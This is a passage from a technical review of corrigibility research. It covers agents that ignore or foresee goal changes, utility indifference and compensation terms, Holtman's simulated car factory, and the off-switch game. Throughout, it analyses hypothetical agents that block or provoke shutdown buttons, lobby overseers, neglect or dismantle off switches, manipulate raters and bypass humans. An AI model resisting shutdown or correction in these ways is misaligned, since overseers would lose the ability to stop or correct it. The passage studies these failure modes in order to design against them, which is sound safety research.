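| Standard reinforcement learner | The reward it will actually receive | Sets both values to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Considers changes | The current function, foreseeing its later behaviour | Avoids the user and both tiles | Rocks |
| Ignores changes | The current function, as if it will never change | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles | Diamonds |

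The considering agent avoids the user because its corrected successor would collect diamonds, and its current reward function subtracts a point for each diamond. The ignoring agent sets out to collect rocks and takes the shortest route, which passes the user. The user corrects its reward function, and the agent then collects diamonds instead.

This good result depends partly on the layout of the grid. The ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor looks for the user. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would keep collecting rocks until somebody came over to correct it. If one of the two stored values lay on the shortest path, the agent would step on it even though this would flip its own goal. The design removes the agent's reason to resist correction, but people still have to deliver the correction and keep the controls out of the agent's way.

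An ignoring agent also can't prepare for an update that it has good reason to expect. It may start work that it will have to undo once its goal changes, like the robot that begins a two-hour job shortly before its nightly interruption.

### When ignoring a change removes the incentive

Everitt and colleagues prove their claims with causal diagrams. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a causal path from the agent's action to the reward it is maximising. An ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function will choose all its later actions, which removes the path that runs through its future behaviour. Two further assumptions close the remaining paths:

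- The reward function is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- The reward function is state-based, so it scores what happens in the world and gives no points for having one reward function or another.

Under these assumptions, the ignoring agent has no incentive to change or preserve its reward function. The result for the considering agent is weaker and requires a third assumption, that the reward function carries no information about how the world works. The considering agent may then have an incentive to preserve its reward function, but it has no other incentive to influence it.

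Each assumption can fail in practice. The privacy assumption fails if others can inspect the agent's reward function and respond to it. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Oversight could have the same effect. If operators read the reward function and lock the storeroom whenever they dislike it, the function affects the world directly, and even an ignoring agent gains by changing what they will read. The third assumption fails if the user's corrections reveal useful information. A considering agent might then provoke a correction to get that information.

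### An agent that learns its own future value

The agents above either know how a modification will change their behaviour or leave that change out of their calculations. An agent in the real world would have to learn how modifications affect its behaviour. It also can't work out in advance what a more powerful version of itself would decide, because that calculation needs the more powerful version's computing power.

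Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, suggests that the agent learn a model of itself from experience. At each step, it calculates how much discounted utility followed each of its past actions. It adds these values to its history as if they were observations, then searches for the single most probable program that explains the whole history. The program therefore models the agent and its environment together. The agent then chooses the action that the program predicts will lead to the highest value.

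The self-modelling agent makes no assumption about what it will look like later. If extra memory has led to higher values in the past, it learns to seek extra memory. Likewise, it should learn to avoid corrections if lower values have followed them. It doesn't need to be told that a correction changes its policy, because the past values already reflect the effect. In this respect it resembles ordinary Sarsa, which learns about overrides from the actions it actually took.

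Hibbard runs into the dilemma when choosing whose values the agent should serve. The agent predicts how people would rate a given history, but people's values change over time. If the agent always uses people's latest values, it can raise its score by making people easier to please. Using their values at a fixed date removes this incentive, but the designers will want to move the date forward now and then, which changes the agent's goal each time. An agent that judges its actions by the date currently set may therefore remove the scheduled update from its own program.

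The proposed solution is to use up-to-date values but give a score of zero to any action that raises its own rating by changing the people who rate it. The agent compares how people rate the outcome using their values from before the action with how they rate the same outcome using their later values. In the strictest version, an action scores zero if the later rating is higher at any time. Looser versions use the average difference or its trend. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that this works, because it relies on the agent's learned model to generalise from past manipulation to new kinds. He suggests estimating the probability of failure instead.

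Another drawback of the strict test is that it does not distinguish teaching from manipulation. People sometimes come to value an outcome more for good reasons, perhaps because they have learned something, but an action that taught them would still fail the test.

### Putting AIXI inside its own world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI, which has no model of itself, to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. AIXI assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy, which makes it "ignorant" in the terms of the 2016 paper.

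The most direct way to change this is to let AIXI predict its own actions the way it predicts its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that generate the whole sequence of actions and percepts, and it plans using their predictions of percepts.

Joint AIXI can provably fail to learn a very easy environment, in which the agent picks 0 or 1 and immediately receives the same number as its reward. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the percepts it has seen shrinks to zero over time. The original AIXI doesn't have this problem, because it treats actions as given and only predicts what follows them. Joint AIXI must also predict the actions, and a strange enough sequence of actions spoils its predictions of everything else.

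This matters for overrides because an overridden agent's actions come partly from outside. Safe interruptibility requires an agent to cope with any pattern of overrides, and an agent that tries to explain its own actions is more vulnerable to odd patterns than one that doesn't. The danger is remote, though, because no computer program could generate the harmful sequence. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI's own policy would ever produce it. They show that rescaling the predictions so that the probabilities sum to 1 lets joint AIXI learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions, but it isn't known whether this works in environments with real randomness.

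The deeper trouble is that AIXI is harder to compute than any of the environments it considers, so it can't appear among its own hypotheses. There are several ways round this:

- Reflective AIXI has access to a special oracle that answers questions about programs which use the same oracle. This puts the agent at the same level as its hypotheses, so it can consider worlds that contain agents like itself.
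- Self-AIXI keeps two separate sets of beliefs, one about its environment and one about its own policy, and plans only one step ahead.
- Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring go furthest, with a model in which the agent is just a string of bits in the memory of the machine that runs the world, and the machine can overwrite those bits like any others.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI and doubt that the Orseau–Ring model assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would respond to a chance to improve itself.

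### Can a self-predicting agent ignore its own correction?

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also predict actions and percepts together. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes both the agent and its surroundings. If the agent's prior gives some weight to the true universe, its predictions converge to the truth, including those about its own actions. This convergence covers the whole future, so in the long run the agent should also give the right probability to overrides that haven't happened yet and can't stay unaware of them.

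It can still leave this knowledge out of its plans. The framework includes two kinds of planner with the same beliefs. The "embedded Bayes-optimal" agent uses its model of the environment but replaces its self-model with whatever policy it is considering. The one-step planner chooses its next action freely, and then values the result by letting the self-model choose every action after that:

Q(h, a) = E[ r + γ · V(h′; self-model) ].

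The framework was built to study how agents cooperate, so applying it to overrides is an inference from these formulas. If an operator stops the warehouse robot on 80 per cent of its outdoor steps, the self-model learns from executed actions that the robot carries a box on only one outdoor step in five. For the one-step planner, the value of being outdoors is then 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so going outside is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Sorting boxes is worth 6, so the robot stays indoors. The Bayes-optimal robot has the same self-model but plans as if it will carry a box on every outdoor step. It therefore values going outside at 9 and goes out.

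Recording executed actions kept the finite planner indifferent to overrides, because the overrides then didn't distort its model of the world. But the same record reveals the overrides to the one-step planner. If the robot has also learned that it carries freely once its remote control is disabled, it has a reason to disable the control. The more steps a planner chooses freely before it falls back on its self-model, the less weight it gives to overrides. The one-step planner matters in practice because it is closer to successful systems such as MuZero, which use a learned policy to avoid planning far ahead.

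Even the Bayes-optimal agent isn't perfectly ignorant, because it treats its own actions as evidence about which universe it lives in. Suppose it assigns 90 per cent probability to a universe where an operator stops it from carrying a box on 95 per cent of the steps when a red light is on, and 10 per cent to a universe with no operator, where it always carries the box. When it considers carrying the box under the red light, it updates its beliefs as if it had already done so. That action has a probability of 0.05 in the first universe and 1 in the second, so its confidence that there is an operator drops to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.1), or about 31 per cent. Its forecasts of anything else the operator might do shift as well.

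*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) raises the more general objection that safe interruptibility works only if the model's states leave out the agent itself and its shutdown signals. Hudson instead makes the agent's goal part of the state. An optimal policy in this model takes into account that a new goal will bring new behaviour, so an ordinary far-sighted agent is realistic by default. Because the agent cannot overlook a future change of goal, Hudson's remedy is to change what it wants.

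The objection is too strong as a claim about what is possible, since Everitt and colleagues had already noted in 2016 that an agent could understand self-modification and still maximise the ignorant value function. But it does show that designers must tell the planner which part of its world-model describes its own future choices, so that it can replace those predictions with the policy it is considering. This is easy when the model represents actions separately, but much harder when one learned program predicts everything at once, as in Hibbard's design.

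Deliberate ignorance may also be unstable because of the asymmetry Everitt and Hutter point out. If an agent rewrites itself many times, or its developers keep retraining it for better performance, it can move towards realism by chance more easily than it can move back.

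## Can an agent be made indifferent to having its goal changed?

An ignorant agent accepts a change of goal because it leaves the change out of its plans. Utility indifference lets the agent foresee the change but adjusts its goal so that it loses no value when the change happens. At the moment of correction, the agent receives a compensatory reward equal to the value it would otherwise lose. If the correction would raise its score, the compensation is negative, so the agent has no reason to cause the correction either.

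### Armstrong's explosives

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose goals nobody fully understands and a person ready to blow it up if it turns against humanity. A capable AI could take control of the explosives first. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would probably leave the explosives alone, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail.

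To bring this about, the designers make the explosion depend on a random event X, such as a quantum measurement. If X comes out as 1, the explosives are almost certain to go off. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Let u be the AI's original utility function, U₁ the average utility of the worlds where X = 1, and U₀ the average where X = 0. The new utility function v is the same as u when X = 0. When X = 1, it is

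v = u − U₁ + U₀.

The average is now U₀ either way. For example, if survival is worth 50 and destruction 0, every world in which the AI is destroyed gains 50. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before X don't depend on the probability that X = 1. The designers don't need to understand u, only to be able to add the correction to it.

Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement because its probability stays fixed. If the AI could work out that X was certain to be 1, U₀ would be an average over no worlds, and the formula would divide zero by zero. Armstrong also warns that an AI that rewrites its own utility function might undermine the correction, for example by giving more utility to defecting in worlds where X never happens.

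### A worked example with a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues apply the idea to a button, and the agent can influence whether anyone presses it. Their model has three steps. The agent takes an action a₁, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and takes a final action a₂. The designers supply a normal utility function U_N and a shutdown utility function U_S, which rewards shutting down. The agent maximises U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does, where the correction term is

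f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

Suppose the warehouse robot scores 10 on its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will. It can give up 1 point to block the signal, which cuts the chance to 10 per cent, or to misbehave and provoke a press, which raises it to 90 per cent. The table gives the expected value of each action when shutting down scores a fixed 1, when it scores a fixed 20, and when the designers add the correction term.

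| Action | Chance of a press | Shutdown scores 1 | Shutdown scores 20 | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 5.5 | 15 | 10 |
| Block the signal | 0.1 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Provoke a press | 0.9 | 1.8 | 18.9 | 9 |

Without the correction, the robot blocks the signal when the shutdown score is low and provokes a press when it is high. With the correction, a press after leaving the button alone is worth 10 whatever the shutdown score, because f makes up the difference. The robot then gains nothing by blocking the signal or provoking a press, and loses 1 by doing either.

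A fixed score of 10 would also have worked here, but only until the robot's prospects changed. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery and so has much more to lose from shutdown. If the robot's normal goal became worth 30, a fixed score of 10 would make blocking worth 27.1 and leaving the button alone worth 20. The correction term adjusts to the new prospects.

Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, because f is already settled by then and can't affect the choice of a₂. They also prove that it won't make even a small sacrifice to change the chance of a press. Before it sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like a U_N maximiser that is certain nobody will.

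### Where the 2015 construction fails

An agent that acts as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the robot is writing control software for a forklift. Software that obeys the button takes slightly longer to write, which reduces the value of the normal goal from 10 to 9.99. With careless software that ignores the button, the forklift would keep driving after a shutdown, an outcome worth −1,000 under U_S. But the correction term for the careless software is 10 + 1,000, so a press is still worth 10 to the robot. The robot therefore prefers the careless software, which is worth 10 instead of 9.99.

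Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however large the harm, because the compensation covers the damage in full. They think this is hard to fix because the same balancing that removes the incentive to interfere with the button also causes the neglect. A true U_N maximiser would take the saving too, so an agent can't both behave exactly like one and maintain its own off switch.

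Another failure comes from averaging only over the cases where nobody presses the button. In an example from the 2015 paper, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin has an expected value of 5. But the agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average over unpressed cases is 10. The correction gives the agent 10 in the pressed cases too, so it builds the arm.

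In effect, the agent treats a commitment to shut down after bad luck as a way of preventing the bad luck. It might take wild gambles, or commit itself to doing damage after a disappointing result so that people will shut it down. If its programmers were likely to shut it down after something that U_N counts as good news, it would have a reason to change the programmers. Soares and colleagues suggest that reasoning about what an action causes, instead of what it is evidence for, might solve this problem. They report that Armstrong's version of indifference keeps agents from neglecting the shutdown mechanism but makes them act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. Later impossibility theorems make this conflict precise.

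The method also assumes that somebody can write U_S. If an agent is told to shut down when it is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down safely could keep parts of the agent running for days.

### Going around the button

Carey shows that a simpler form of compensation can fail even earlier. In these examples, the agent must obey a shutdown instruction, but people can give one only in certain states. When the agent shuts down, it receives the reward it would have expected if it had continued from that state. This makes it indifferent to shutdown once it is in such a state, but not while it is deciding whether to enter one.

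The agent goes to the button and lets people shut it down if avoiding the button is slightly worse for it, but goes around the button if doing so brings a small gain. Carey thinks a gain is just as realistic as a loss, since the agent might find another use for the button's parts or computing power. The agent could also remove the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown, so this version does not preserve shutdown behaviour in successors either.

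The 2015 correction has the same weakness. It removes the advantage of avoiding shutdown, but the agent will still dismantle the button if doing so raises the value of the normal goal even slightly.

Carey also considers giving the agent the reward it would have received by avoiding shutdown altogether. If the agent is exactly indifferent, its preferences often don't determine what it will do. It could defer to a human whenever its options tie, but then it would defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of letting it act on its own.

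### Three aims under one name

Armstrong and O'Rourke distinguish three goals of indifference methods: making rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to manipulate that event, making the agent act as if an event can't happen, and changing the agent's reward function without the agent preparing for the change.

In their example, a robot at the door of a concert is supposed to give wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink. Humans check 1 per cent of the time, and the robot loses a point if they find a mistake. It can ask for identification, but it loses a point for that too. Later it works at the bar, where it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. Half the visitors are under age. Giving wristbands only to people who look old enough earns about 0.50 points per visitor on average, but giving them to everybody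 earns 0.99, so the robot does that.

The designers want the bar reward to depend on wristbands without giving the robot a reason to hand out more of them. They can replace "this person has a wristband" with "this person would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification". The robot can't change what would have happened, so Armstrong and O'Rourke call the event "unriggable". But people then can't use the real event to control the robot. To keep that control, the designers can instead score a drink only when a human has checked the visitor. The robot gains a point if the visitor was old enough and loses one if not, and it can't influence which visitors the human will check.

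Giving an agent the same fixed reward whenever an event happens can make it act as if the event can't happen. For example, if the agent gets a fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads, it will bet as though the coin always lands tails, because its bets affect its reward only when the coin lands tails. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that this works for any unriggable event, and they use it to make a robot behave as if a human were going to check every visitor.

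This condition also explains the problems with the coin and the arm. The 2015 agent acts as if nobody will press the button, but it can decide when a press happens, so the event is riggable. Armstrong's quantum measurement was safer because the AI couldn't change its probability.

**Changing the reward function without preparation.** When the robot moves from the door to the bar, its reward function changes from R to R′. At that moment it receives

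C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h),

where h is its history so far, V*(R, h) is the best value it could still have obtained under the old reward function, and V(R′, h) is what it expects under the new one. The second term cancels anything the robot gained by preparing for the bar, so it has no reason to hand out extra wristbands. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent acts optimally for R before the change and optimally for R′ afterwards.

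Because the agent calculates C after seeing what has happened, it gains nothing by building the button-pressing arm. If the coin has already landed tails, the agent can get nothing more from the old goal, so C has nothing to compensate for. Building the arm is then worth 5, the same as watching. But the agent would also lose nothing by deleting C from its own program. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest scaling down the subtracted term very slightly, so that the agent would lose something by deleting C.

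### Compensating AIXI

Armstrong has also sketched how to apply indifference to AIXI. The agent starts with one reward function, and certain observations replace it with another. Let rₜ be the reward function at step t, o the next observation and h′ the history after it. There are two ways to value the future under a given policy:

V(h, rₜ) = E[ rₜ(o) + γ · V(h′, rₜ) ],

W(h, rₜ) = E[ rₜ(o) + γ · W(h′, rₜ₊₁) ].

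An ignorant agent maximises V, which uses the current reward function throughout. A hedonistic agent maximises W, which switches to the new reward function after each change and so gives the reward the agent will actually receive. Maximising V removes the incentive to steer towards a reward function that gives more reward, but the agent then plans with an estimate of its future reward that it knows is wrong.

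Compensation makes the two agree. Whenever the reward function changes, the agent receives

C = V(h′, rₜ) − V(h′, rₜ₊₁).

If the agent expects a total reward of 10 under the old reward function and 4 under the new one, it receives 6 in compensation. If it expects 15 under the new one, it loses 5. With this compensation included, its actual rewards have the same expected total as V, so it can maximise the reward it will actually receive and still be indifferent to the change.

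Because AIXI is uncomputable, a more realistic agent has to rely on a probability estimator, which it may be able to replace with a better one. The agent also uses this estimator to calculate its compensation, which creates a new loophole. In Armstrong's example, under one estimator the expected reward is 1 from the old reward function and 0 from the new one, while under another estimator both are 0. When the reward function changes, an agent using the first estimator receives compensation of 1 and an agent using the second receives none. An agent that expects the change therefore has a reason to choose its estimator based on compensation rather than accuracy.

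Armstrong's remedy, double indifference, adds a second compensation. It subtracts the future payments the agent expects to receive with its later estimators, and adds the payments it would have received if its present estimator had calculated them. But the second compensation also depends on the estimator, so it must correct for its own future values, which makes the definition recursive.

Armstrong's sketch proposes a corrigible AIXI but doesn't prove that one exists, partly because it doesn't show that the recursion converges in general. With rewards between 0 and 1, each first compensation is at most 1/(1 − γ) in size, and their discounted sum is at most 1/(1 − γ)². The second compensation stays bounded if γ is below 0.5, but Armstrong found general convergence harder to establish. Even at γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one, so this result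 covers only very short-sighted agents. Armstrong also says that the arguments still need checking, and that a full treatment would need a theory of how estimators can estimate one another.

### Holtman's car factory

Koen Holtman, a systems engineer, developed indifference further and tested it in simulations. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) describes an agent that runs a car factory and can make ten cars per step. A petrol car is worth 2 points and an electric car 1. After six steps, people press a button because they no longer want petrol cars, and the agent then loses 2 points for each new petrol car. The agent can give up one car in a step to lobby people to press the button later or earlier.

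Without a correction, the agent lobbies for delay whenever lobbying has any effect. The designers could try to balance the rewards by hand. In one set of simulations, the agent stopped lobbying when electric cars were worth exactly 2 points after the press. At 1.5 points it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one.

Holtman instead has the agent calculate the balance when somebody presses the button:

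f = V(normal goal) − V(shutdown goal).

The agent calculates both values from the state of the world at that moment. If the factory ran forever with γ = 0.9, making petrol cars under the old goal would be worth 200 and making electric cars under the new one would be worth 100, so the agent would receive the difference of 100. In the simulations, the agent stopped lobbying, however much influence it had.

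Unlike the 2015 formula, this one doesn't condition on nobody pressing the button. The difference matters because Holtman's simulated agent can predict the press with certainty, so the 2015 formula would require an average over cases with zero probability. When Holtman adapted the 2015 formula to the factory and set such averages to zero, the agent lobbied again.

Holtman also ran a version of the coin-and-arm scenario. With the 2015 correction, the agent gambled even when it had only a 30 per cent chance of winning. With Holtman's correction, it judged the gamble by the odds alone, so it still gambled when its chance of winning was 50 per cent or better, even though losing would make the arm press the button. Holtman's remedy is to ensure that building such an arm uses resources.

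### What Holtman's agent protects

Soares and colleagues treated the agent's utility function as outside the world, where nothing could alter it. Holtman makes the reward function part of the world, so the agent can lose or rewrite it. The resulting agent is realistic and protects its current reward function, including the shutdown goal.

For example, suppose an intact agent would earn 100 after the press and receive 100 in compensation. An agent that had damaged its shutdown goal beforehand might earn only 70 by the original standard. Its compensation would still be 100, because the formula subtracts what an intact agent would have earned, so the damaged agent ends up with 30 less. Holtman proves that the agent prefers to keep its shutdown goal intact as long as there is some chance of a press.

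The correction doesn't protect the equipment the agent would need after the button is pressed. In one simulation, the agent could give up one car to stop a process that would disable electric car production. It didn't, because it was planning as if it would go on making petrol cars. For the same reason, it was indifferent to whether a second assembly line had a stop function. Holtman fixed both problems with a penalty of 10,000 points per step whenever the value achievable under the shutdown goal fell below 5.

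A helper agent that makes only petrol engines would avoid the penalty, because the reward function counts only finished cars. Holtman expects a capable agent to prefer helpers that it can stop or redirect, since its own needs may change, but doesn't prove this.

Holtman concludes that the agent meets all five of the 2015 desiderata, as well as a sixth that requires it to maintain the equipment needed for shutdown. The proofs show only that, under certain conditions, the agent pursues the normal goal before the press and the shutdown goal afterwards. The requirements not to cause or prevent a press also depend on making it disadvantageous for the agent to tamper with the button. In the simulations, the agent was indifferent between making cars and disabling the button when both gave the same output, but it disabled the button when doing so raised output by 1 per cent. Carey found the same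 weakness, and Holtman deals with it through physical security and rules in the reward function, not through the correction term.

The agent must also be able to keep its reward function intact. In another simulation, a "Bribal Cat" offered the agent extra petrol cars to delete its correction term, and six cars were enough. With a penalty of 10,000 points for changing the reward function, the bribe had to be about 5,000 cars. But if the penalty is very large, anyone who threatens to alter the reward function can extort cars from the agent, and the agent might devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from giant meteorites.

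The first version of the proof also required the rest of the world to react the same way whichever reward function the agent contains. Holtman learned why this condition mattered by trying to prove the result without it. The correction subtracts what an agent with only the shutdown goal would earn. If the real agent could build a device that detected such an agent and sabotaged its production, the subtracted amount would fall and the real agent's compensation would rise. The device would never harm the real agent. In the simulations, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage".

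A LessWrong reference article, also titled *Utility indifference*, gives a general reason to expect this kind of problem. It describes a similar correction as flawed, following an argument by Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, because the formula subtracts a utility function and an agent can gain by lowering anything it subtracts. Holtman's revised correction calculates both values with the agent's real reward function still in place, so the device has nothing to detect. This closes the loophole and removes the extra condition, but the formula still contains a subtracted term.

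### Changing the goal more than once

A shutdown button allows one change, to a goal the designers must write in advance. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) replaces the button with an input terminal through which authorised people can upload a new reward function at any time. A fixed outer reward function rewards the agent according to the latest upload and compensates it for each change with the value of the old upload minus the value of the new one.

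Holtman proves that this agent always takes the action that would be best if the current upload never changed. The proof covers every MDP of the kind described, provided the terminal works properly. If the terminal is also sufficiently isolated from the rest of the world, the agent is indifferent to who or what controls future uploads. Holtman says this only partly suppresses the incentive to manipulate people in some cases. The agent might still take the terminal apart for useful components, or scrap machinery that its current goal doesn't need but a later one would.

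Like an ignorant agent, an indifferent agent doesn't prepare for a change to its goal, even when it knows the change is coming. In the factory, it gave up one step of production to improve the petrol line just before people pressed the button, and never used the improvement. The agent also doesn't protect people from their own mistakes, and will pursue a worse goal if they upload one.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gets a similar result by changing the agent's model instead of its rewards. The agent learns a model of the real world, then makes an altered copy in which, for instance, the stop button has no effect. It finds the best action in the altered model and takes that action in the real world. A warehouse robot built this way would have no incentive to disable its remote control, because the remote does nothing in the world it plans for. This design avoids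 the compensatory rewards and the subtraction that led to virtual self-sabotage. But the robot would also have no incentive to look after the remote, and might take it apart if the parts were useful.

Holtman uses the same method for a terminal that accepts new reward functions and for an interlock meant to stop an agent automatically before it undergoes an intelligence explosion. Designers must specify which part of the model to alter, so they need to know how the model represents the button.

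### Can the agent's model pick out the button?

Critics object that Holtman's guarantees assume a known environment and a model in which the designers can identify "someone has pressed the button". If the agent receives only a 0 or a 1 from a sensor, it isn't clear how AIXI could distinguish the worlds where a human pressed the button from those where a rock fell on it. A system based on today's machine learning might have an even messier model. The critics also argue that Holtman proves a formal property that may match corrigible behaviour only in some situations.

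Holtman largely accepts that last point but rejects the need to tell a human from a rock. In this design, any button press stops the agent, whatever caused it. Holtman doesn't trust a learned classifier to tell them apart in every emergency, and would rather accept an occasional accidental stop. Existing AI systems recognise simple binary signals reliably. When the agent uses a learned model, Holtman proposes testing it under the conditions in which it will work, then keeping those conditions stable, for example by confining the agent to a factory.

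The critics reply that people might not survive testing a sufficiently powerful agent, and that nobody can keep the world from changing after the tests. Holtman answers that engineers can reduce the risk but never eliminate it, and advises against building a system that redesigns its whole way of reasoning. Holtman also acknowledges that AIXI can make prediction errors that the agent in the proofs can't, and that these could weaken the safety layer.

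Holtman's reply works well for the signal itself, because designers can build the sensor and decide which input counts as a press. It works less well for the rest of the design, which needs predictions and definitions that a button's binary signal doesn't supply. To calculate compensation, the agent must predict how well it would do under each goal, and an error in either prediction gives it a reason to seek or avoid the press. The penalty for neglecting equipment depends on similar predictions, and a rule against unstoppable helpers would need a definition of a helper.

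## Does uncertainty about its goal make an agent accept shutdown?

An indifferent agent loses nothing when someone presses its off switch, but an agent that is uncertain of its goal can learn from the press. If the agent's job is to serve a person whose preferences it only partly knows, and that person reaches for the switch, the agent has evidence that its plan was bad. It therefore has a reason to keep the switch working.

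Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a game between a robot and a human. The robot has one possible action, worth U to the human, and moves first. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.
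- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.

The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Both receive the same payoff, because the robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility. Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an action worth U go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is then

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0).

If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U], which is never more than the value of the better option between acting and switching off. The robot gains from waiting only if the human is more likely to stop bad actions than good ones.

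### What asking is worth

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking it at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice will approve, and the hotels she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from avoiding a 40 per cent chance of a hotel worth −20 on average.

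Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, even if it is almost sure which. They compare this to the standard theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

Now suppose that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the hotel is like. Asking is then worth 18(1 − ε) − 8ε = 18 − 26ε, which drops below 10 once ε exceeds about 31 per cent. A more confident Rob tolerates far fewer mistakes:

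| Rob's belief about the hotel's value | Book at once | Ask an Alice who never errs | Error rate above which Rob won't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Anything from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| Exactly 40 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

In the last row, Rob has nothing to learn from Alice, so any chance that she will make a mistake is a reason to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

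Their own model of human error is gentler, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability of letting an action go ahead is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. For a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact condition for waiting:

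|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

Suppose μ is 10 and β is 5, so the human would wrongly stop an action worth exactly 10 about 12 per cent of the time. A robot with a σ of 20 waits for approval. If further evidence reduces σ to 9 but leaves μ unchanged, the robot acts without asking.

Designers could try to keep the robot more uncertain about its goal than its evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

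### Which human mistakes matter

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions about bell curves and a particular pattern of error. They show that the robot's choice depends on just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the human's reliability in each case. In Rob's case, asking beats booking at once if

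8 × P(Alice refuses a bad hotel) > 18 × P(Alice refuses a good hotel).

If Alice catches every bad hotel, Rob keeps asking as long as she turns down less than 44 per cent of the good ones. If she catches only half of the bad ones, the limit is 22 per cent. Approving bad hotels reduces the benefit of asking but can't make it worse than booking at once, since an Alice who approves everything gives the same result. So only needless refusals give the robot a reason to bypass its overseer. This is awkward for safety, because a careful operator who presses the switch whenever in doubt will often refuse needlessly.

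Wängberg and colleagues model a human who errs as trying to minimise their own utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, call this unrealistic and object that the robot in that model never learns what the human wants. In their version, the robot learns from the human's choices between options. They prove that if the human's rationality is limited, the robot will stay under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about the human's utility. A standard neural network that outputs a single best estimate does not represent this uncertainty. They also show that a person forced to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to the robot, because they may choose differently next time.

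The original game also attaches no penalty to asking. In the second row of the table, asking gains Rob only 0.5, so a delay that lowered Alice's utility by more than that would stop Rob from asking.

### Hearing an answer and obeying it

Neth drops the assumption that the robot has perfect access to Alice's preferences. Even if Alice knows what she wants, Rob might mishear her or she might lie. She might also be deceiving herself. If Rob holds the more confident belief in the table and thinks her answer has a 2 per cent chance of being misleading, asking and then obeying is worth 39.7, less than the 40 from booking at once. If Rob could ask and then decide freely, a "no" would lower the hotel's expected value to about 2.8, which is still positive, so Rob would book it anyway. The theorem about free information still holds, but it only gives Rob a reason to listen to Alice's answer, which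 doesn't mean Rob has a reason to obey it.

Neth questions two further assumptions about whether the robot would want to listen. First, the theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility, but some agents that give extra weight to the worst case will refuse free information because it might mislead them. Second, the theorem requires the agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should allow for mistakes in its own reasoning, and in some situations it should therefore refuse to learn.

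A robot that can learn about its goal in other ways may not need the human's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of other sources as a further condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a reasonably rational human.

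### The wrong uncertainty

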